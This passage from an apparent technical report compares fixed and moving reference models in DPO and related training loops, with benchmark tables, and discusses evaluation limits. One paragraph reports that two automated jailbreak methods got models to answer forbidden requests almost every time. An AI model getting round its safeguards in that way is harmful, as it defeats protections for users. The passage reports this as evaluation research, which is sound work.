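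Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2024), in *Learn Your Reference Model for Real Good Alignment*, argue that the model benefits when its reference is updated during training instead of held fixed. DPO often lowers the probability of both answers in a pair, and the lost probability goes to other texts that the training data never covered. As the training signal weakens, training may become unable to reverse this. As remedies, they tested copying the model into the reference at regular intervals and blending a little of the model into the reference after every step. They call these *trust region* methods, although the region moves with the model.

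Moving the reference often gave better results than keeping it fixed. On AlpacaEval 2, a test of following instructions in which GPT-4 compares answers, an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 base model trained with DPO and a fixed reference won 18.2% of comparisons after a correction for length. It won 27.3% with blending and 27.7% with periodic copying. On Arena-Hard, another test judged by GPT-4, it won 15.9% with a fixed reference, 21.3% with blending and 20.2% with periodic copying. When training started from a Llama model that already followed instructions well, the gains on AlpacaEval 2 shrank to about three points, and those on Arena-Hard were within the margin of error.

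Some of the large gain may come from tuning. The blending weight and copying interval used for the Llama base figures were the ones that scored best for DPO on AlpacaEval 2 itself, while the fixed-reference scores came from an earlier paper. With a blending weight of 0.2 instead of 0.8, the moving reference did slightly worse than plain DPO. On both tasks tested with Pythia, another family of open models, the 6.9-billion-parameter model lost more comparisons against plain DPO than it won at the chosen blending weight of 0.6.

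Updating the reference too often could also make results much worse. On a dialogue task, copying the policy into the reference every 64 steps won 29.6% of comparisons with plain DPO and lost 51.0%, while copying every 512 steps won 41.8% and lost 34.2%. Gorbatovski and colleagues left out the most frequent updates for the Llama models because training became unstable.

The dialogue run with the best interval, 512 steps, replaced its reference only twice. It had about 1,256 steps, since it covered 160,800 examples in batches of 128. The Llama run with an interval of 32 replaced its reference 14 times in about 478 steps. Both runs ended after one pass through the data, so neither tests what happens when the loop continues indefinitely.

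In the ideal case, DPO ends at its reference tilted by the inferred scores, with a tilt of size $1/\beta$. With $\beta=0.05$, replacing the reference twice would then allow three tilts of size 20. These equal a single tilt of size 60, which a fixed reference would give with $\beta$ of about 0.017. If replacing the reference had no other effect, a developer could get the same benefit by lowering $\beta$ to weaken the penalty.

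Gorbatovski and colleagues checked this by varying $\beta$ on a 2.8-billion-parameter model. At small KL divergences from the original, models trained with fixed and moving references gave answers of similar quality. At larger divergences, quality fell sooner with a fixed reference and reached a higher peak with a moving one. Quality therefore depended on the path of training as well as the distance from the original. The better models did end up farther from the original, which the team considers acceptable when quality improves.

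A weaker penalty can nevertheless recover part of what a fixed reference seems to cost. Liu, Liu and Cohan (2024), in *Understanding Reference Policies in Direct Preference Optimization*, kept the reference fixed and varied $\beta$ on two 7-billion-parameter models, again using AlpacaEval 2:

| Penalty weight β | Mistral model | Tulu 2 model |
|---|---|---|
| Before DPO | 7.57 | 8.50 |
| 0.1 | 14.03 | 9.38 |
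| 0.05 | 13.29 | 9.96 |
| 0.02 | 16.06 | 10.46 |
| 0.01 | 16.25 | 7.86 |
| 0.005 | 12.36 | degenerate output |

Earlier projects had set $\beta$ to 0.1 for both models, so part of the apparent disadvantage of a fixed reference came from too strong a penalty. But halving $\beta$ below its best value quickly hurt performance. Methods that removed the reference from the same training objective didn't beat DPO with a well-chosen penalty.

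As the penalty was weakened, the Mistral model kept getting better at ranking answers even after the quality of its own answers had dropped. It gave the preferred answer a higher probability in 49.5% of test pairs with $\beta=0.1$, 60.5% with 0.01, and 70.4% with 0.005, but the answers it wrote scored worst at 0.005. A developer who watched only the training objective would therefore have weakened the penalty too far. Liu and colleagues found that a weaker penalty produced extreme probability changes for a larger share of words and word parts, and they suspect that this makes the model unstable.

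### Long training for reasoning

Developers face the most pressure to move or remove the reference when they train models for mathematical reasoning, where a program can check final answers and long training runs are common. DAPO, a method ByteDance published in 2025, drops the KL penalty. Its developers argue that a model learning to reason at length has to move far from its starting point anyway. Nvidia's ProRL, from the same year, keeps the penalty but periodically resets the reference to a recent copy of the model, because the penalty otherwise grows until it dominates training.

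Nvidia trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for more than 2,000 steps with a penalty for moving away from a reference model, and reset that reference during training. It reported that the trained model solved some problems on which the starting model failed in every attempt. A strict penalty for moving away from the starting model would make such gains hard to achieve, because it also holds back good answers that the starting model rarely gives. Resetting the reference avoids this problem but, like re-centring a trust region, puts no fixed limit on the total change.

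The six-round loop from *Extreme Region Policy Distillation*, described earlier, comes with a round-by-round record of this kind of drift. Each round limited the change relative to the previous round's distilled model. The team measured KL divergence from the base model throughout:

| Round | Average score | KL from the base model, nats per token |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 67.9 | 0 |
| 1 | 71.1 | 0.010 |
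| 2 | 73.6 | 0.026 |
| 3 | 76.4 | 0.037 |
| 4 | 79.3 | 0.062 |
| 5 | 79.9 | 0.065 |
| 6 | 80.6 | 0.073 |

The divergence rose in every round. The first four rounds each added between 2.5 and 3.2 points, and the last two added less than one point each. The base model's solutions to one test competition averaged about 19,800 tokens, so a divergence of 0.073 nats per token adds up to about 1,450 nats per solution. The model's answers became considerably longer after the fourth round, which increases the total further.

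The same paper has evidence that some of this drift is unnecessary. Another three-round run added a reward for keeping the model's word choice varied. The model ended with a divergence from the base of 0.032 nats per token, compared with 0.037 without the reward, and scored slightly higher on the two competitions reported (85.6 and 76.0, compared with 84.5 and 73.5). Its word choice became somewhat more varied over the three rounds, whereas it had become less varied in the original run.

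An explicit penalty also reduced drift, but it made the improvement in score smaller. In a one-round test on a different 3-billion-parameter model, distillation without a penalty raised the score on one competition from 63.9 to 73.3, with a divergence of 0.026. The strongest penalty cut the divergence to 0.014 and still achieved 70.2, about two thirds of the gain. Weaker penalties gave scores of 69.6 and 71.7. Scores did not fall steadily as the penalty got stronger, so the exact trade-off is uncertain. A six-round run that stays tied to the base model would be more informative than this one-round test, but the paper does not include one.

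The drift here came with rising reward, as in the iterative BOND runs, and is not in itself a sign of harm. A developer can't tell from either result what the same amount of drift would do under a critic that consistently overrates a harmful action.

### A human reference in Diplomacy

A fixed human reference improved the performance of Diplodocus, a set of agents that researchers at Meta built in 2022 to play the board game Diplomacy. In Diplomacy, seven players form and break alliances. The researchers used a version without messages, so players had to infer one another's intentions from their moves.

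The team first trained a model to imitate human games. The agents then played against themselves, and at each turn a planning algorithm looked for moves with a high expected score after subtracting a penalty for KL divergence from the human model. One network learned to reproduce the improved choices, and another learned to predict how the games would end. Both networks guided the next round of planning. In this report's terms, the loop has distillation, a re-evaluated critic and a fixed anchor.

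The agents played in a 200-game tournament with 62 human participants, from beginners to experts. Two Diplodocus agents achieved higher average scores than every participant who played more than two games. In a rating based on who beat whom, they ranked first and third.

An agent playing Diplomacy has a particular reason to stay close to human play, because it needs other players to cooperate and self-play without human data can settle on habits that human players don't share. In a two-player game such as Go, a program that plays strangely can still beat everyone. In Diplomacy, the human reference limited how far the agents moved from human play and also made their expectations of other players more realistic.

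This makes Diplodocus good evidence that an anchored loop can run for many rounds and still produce a player better than most of the people it learned from. It is weaker evidence about tasks where success doesn't depend on predicting people. The tournament also measured winning, and an agent can win while occasionally making moves that no person would make. It couldn't show whether a similar penalty would prevent harm outside a game.

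### What the measurements leave out

Nearly all these experiments measure the model's performance, and most also measure how far it has moved from an earlier model. That earlier model often represents human behaviour poorly. The six-round mathematics loop started from a model that other developers had trained to reason at length. Its KL divergence was zero at the start only because the new training hadn't begun. If the earlier training had made some inhuman behaviour common, the loop's own measurements couldn't reveal it.

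Harm is harder to assess from the results. Gorbatovski and colleagues asked GPT-4 to rate responses to 150 provocative prompts for harmlessness, coherence, correctness, helpfulness and level of detail. But most of the comparison between fixed and moving references used the average of these ratings, which can rise even if one of them falls. They also tried two automated methods for getting models to answer forbidden requests. One succeeded every time against every model, and the other succeeded on 94% to 99% of questions with its single best template, so neither a moving nor a fixed reference gave meaningful protection.

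In the RLHF experiment, a simulated judge's score defines the true reward, so the experiment can detect when a small critic disagrees with the judge but not when both are wrong in the same way. The CIFAR-10 retraining experiment had a similar limitation because a classifier provided the rewards, though the experiment did track how the mix of images changed.

Even a perfect judge could miss the rare actions for which a bound matters most. Wolf and colleagues evaluated their policies on 2,000 unseen instructions. Suppose a loop makes a disastrous answer a hundred times more common, from one in a million to one in 10,000. If the policy writes one answer to each instruction, there is an 82% chance that the disastrous answer never appears. The developer would need about 30,000 answers for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once, and a person or an automated judge would still have to recognize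 it.
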